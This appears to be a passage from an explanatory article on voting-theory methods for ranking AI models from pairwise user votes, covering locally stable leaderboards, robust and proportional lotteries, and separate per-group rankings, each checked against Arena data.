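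No rule can guarantee local stability from a tally alone if there are at least four models. If every pair splits evenly, a rule that returns a ranking still has to put some model last. The same tally could come from a population in which half the users rank that model first and the other half have exactly the reverse order. Half the users would then prefer the last model to all the others, which exceeds the limit of a third for four models. The limit is lower for longer lists, falling to a nineteenth for 20 models. To protect minorities, an operator therefore has to know which judgments came from the same person.

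### How to build a locally stable leaderboard

Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that asks each user a series of comparisons, choosing later pairs in light of earlier answers. It aims for approximate stability, where the limit is γ/*k* instead of 1/*k* for some constant γ. To choose a set of *k* models, it works in rounds:

1. Find a lottery over sets of about *k*/2 models such that no single model is likely to appeal to many users more than everything in a randomly drawn set.
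2. From the sets in that lottery, choose the one that satisfies the most users. A user counts as satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good, for them, as their favourite in a random set from the lottery at least about a quarter of the time.
3. Repeat with the users who are still unsatisfied and half as many places, until the places run out.

After each round, at most about a quarter of the remaining users are unsatisfied. The guarantee holds because the number of users left falls faster than the number of places. Among users satisfied in the first round, at most a share 8/*k* can prefer any given outside model to the whole set. The limits for later rounds are 4/*k*, 2/*k* and so on, for a total of 16/*k*, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

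To get a ranking, the algorithm chooses sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models, and lists the new models from each set in turn. This multiplies the limit by four, to about 64/*k*. This guarantee is very weak, because 64/*k* is at least 100 per cent for any list of the top 64 or fewer models. The case for the algorithm therefore depends on how well it does in experiments.

The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to *k*. In one run with 20 models, the ranking algorithm used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time and has no comparable guarantee, used 74,150 users, with a median of 5 comparisons and a maximum of 45. Five comparisons is close to what Arena's users already provide, but Arena would have to choose each user's pairs based on that user's earlier votes. The algorithm also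 assumes that users never contradict themselves, and it can't work from an existing log of votes.

### Results for simulated Arena users

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the method on users simulated from Arena data. They fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of the 20 leading models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a noisy version of that category's ranking.

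With little scatter, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at *k* = 4 and *k* = 5. With moderate scatter it did so only at *k* = 5, and with heavy scatter it never did. Both versions of the new method produced stable rankings at every *k*.

An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro probably explains the violations. It was the top model in two categories that together made up 30 per cent of users, but Bradley–Terry ranked it sixth overall. Thirty per cent is below the one-third limit for a top three but above the limits for a top four or five. These users would have lost little, because their second choices were the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one category and a version of GPT-4o in the other, which Bradley–Terry ranked first and second. Local stability counts how many people prefer an outside model but does not measure how strongly they prefer it.

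### Why maximal lotteries depend on the mix of users

A maximal lottery can divide its probability among several models, but this doesn't reliably serve different groups of users. The lottery is computed from pooled margins, so a small change in the mix of users can change it completely. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two languages, in which every majority is 80 to 20. Among English speakers, model 1 beats both others and model 2 beats model 3. Among Spanish speakers, the results are the same except that model 3 beats model 1, which makes a cycle.

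If 51 per cent of users speak English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner in the pool and gets a probability of 100 per cent. If 49 per cent do, the pooled majorities form a cycle, and the probabilities are 49.5 per cent for model 1, 1 per cent for model 2 and 49.5 per cent for model 3.

A robust lottery is the one with the best guarantee across a range of possible mixes. Write M_w(x,y) for the average margin of model *x* over model *y* when the groups have weights *w*. The robust lottery chooses probabilities p(x) to maximise

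min over *w* and *y* of Σ over x of p(x) × M_w(x,y).

A parameter ρ sets the range by limiting the share of users that may move between groups. With ρ = 0 the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and with ρ = 1 the lottery protects the worst-off group, whatever its size. In the example, the robust lottery for ρ = 1 gives model 1 a probability of two thirds and model 2 a probability of one third. It wins at least 40 per cent of comparisons with any model in either language, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20 per cent against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

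Khalaf and colleagues also derive a value of ρ that allows for sampling error in the groups' shares. With four groups and 37,109 votes, their formula gives a ρ of about 2.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A much larger ρ therefore needs another justification, such as an expected change in the users or a decision that small groups deserve protection.

### Which axioms robust lotteries satisfy

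Robust lotteries are neutral between models. They also satisfy a version of independence of clones that covers inferior copies, so a developer can't reduce other models' probabilities by entering old versions of its own model.

Robust lotteries satisfy Condorcet-consistency only in a restricted form. A model gets a probability of 1 if it never loses to another model under any mix in the range and beats each of the others under at least one mix. A model that beats every other in the pooled judgments may get less. In the example, model 1 is the pooled Condorcet winner whenever English speakers are a majority, but the robust lottery for ρ = 1 gives it a probability of only two thirds.

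Population consistency, the form of reinforcement that maximal lotteries satisfy, fails with three or more models. The same lottery can be the best choice for each of two ranges of mixes but not for their combination, because the worst-case mix can change. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the axiom isn't appropriate for a rule based on worst cases. They prove the weaker result that if two ranges share a robust lottery, the best guarantee for the combination is at least the weighted average of their separate guarantees.

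### Results by language

Khalaf and colleagues computed robust lotteries from Arena votes on 23 models, with 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery for ρ = 1 divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

On votes held out from fitting, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-off language and slightly reduced it in the best-off ones. The gap in overall win rate between fitted and held-out votes also fell, from about 6 percentage points to about 2. The held-out gains suggest that at least some of the differences between languages are real.

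The most striking individual reversals are weaker evidence. The finding that users of other languages preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to a version of Opus 4 depends on 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. If two models were equally good in all four languages, the English result would differ from all three others one time in eight by chance. With 253 possible pairs among 23 models, some reversals could arise this way.

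### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a lottery that reflects the size of each group instead of protecting the worst-off one. Their axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires each option's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is above 0 and can depend on the population.

A tally limits how many judges can rank each option first, though it doesn't reveal how many do. If only 45 per cent of judges prefer B to A, at most 45 per cent can rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore find each option's lowest head-to-head share and make the probabilities proportional to these shares. The table shows the result for the running example of A, B and C, and compares it with the two groups of 20 judges in the first section that produce the same tally.

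| | Worst share | Probability | First choices, one group | First choices, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | 41% | 35% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 9% | 10% | 0% |

In both groups, every model gets at least 91 per cent of its share of first choices. In general, the guaranteed α is 1 divided by the sum of the worst shares, here 1/1.1. For the six-model tally the sum is 2.6, so the guarantee is only 38 per cent. In the divided population, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* together would get 62 per cent of the probability even though nobody ranks any of them first. Kim and colleagues prove that part of this problem is unavoidable, since no rule based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/*m* for every population with *m* options.

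The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a fifth of the judges can't raise its favourite's probability above 60 per cent.

However, no rule can satisfy both this axiom and Condorcet-consistency. If A beats B by 11 to 9, Condorcet-consistency gives A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0, even though nine of the 20 judges prefer B. Kim and colleagues add a setting that, as it increases, shifts probability towards the option whose worst pairwise share is highest. In the limit, the rule becomes Condorcet-consistent. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. As the setting increased, the rule's win rate against a randomly chosen film rose from 60 to 78 per cent, while α fell from 0.49 to 0. Versions of standard RLHF and Nash learning had win rates of 78 and 77 per cent, both with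 an α of 0.

A proportional lottery still gives many people something other than their favourite. In the running example, a judge who ranks B first would get B in only 41 per cent of draws. A system that could identify the users who prefer B could give them B every time.

### Separate rankings for different users

The main objection to looking for a fairer single ranking is that users want different things. Someone who wants help with Polish legal documents has little use for a compromise with people who want English poetry. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, described earlier, goes furthest from a single ranking by estimating separate scores for each prompt. Other leaderboards serve one group. The French government's arena for French-language prompts published its own Bradley–Terry ranking in November 2025 and updates it weekly. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the arena, warns that the ranking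 still depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask, so a group's own leaderboard can have the same problems as a global one.

Moondra and colleagues argue that a few rankings are enough to account for most votes. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes grouped by language, task and combinations of the two. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winning answer at least a chosen probability of winning. Five of the rankings together covered over 96 per cent of votes, compared with 21 per cent for the global ranking at the same threshold.

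That comparison overstates the benefit, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, whatever the voters thought. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the votes they had used to fit the rankings. A better test would use new votes and choose a ranking for each one from the prompt's language and task before looking at the vote.

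Moondra and colleagues report that 72 per cent of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each has an opposite vote on the same pair of models (another passage puts the figure at nearly two thirds). This is consistent with either error or a difference of values. If the better model simply won 64 per cent of the time, the 36 votes against it in every hundred would cancel 36 of those in its favour, which also makes 72 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate disagreement between users from noise without voters' identities. Their rankings by language are better evidence that language matters, because the score gaps were much wider than in rankings fitted to random sets of votes. However, gaps also widen by chance when a group has few votes.

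Ranking models separately for each group of users requires more data, because each ranking uses only part of the votes. Someone also has to choose the groups, and users grouped by language, for example, may still want different things. Haghtalab and colleagues prefer a single ranking partly for this reason, since local stability protects any large enough group of like-minded users, including groups that nobody has identified. A company that can offer its customers only one model can't use separate rankings unless it decides how much weight to give each group.
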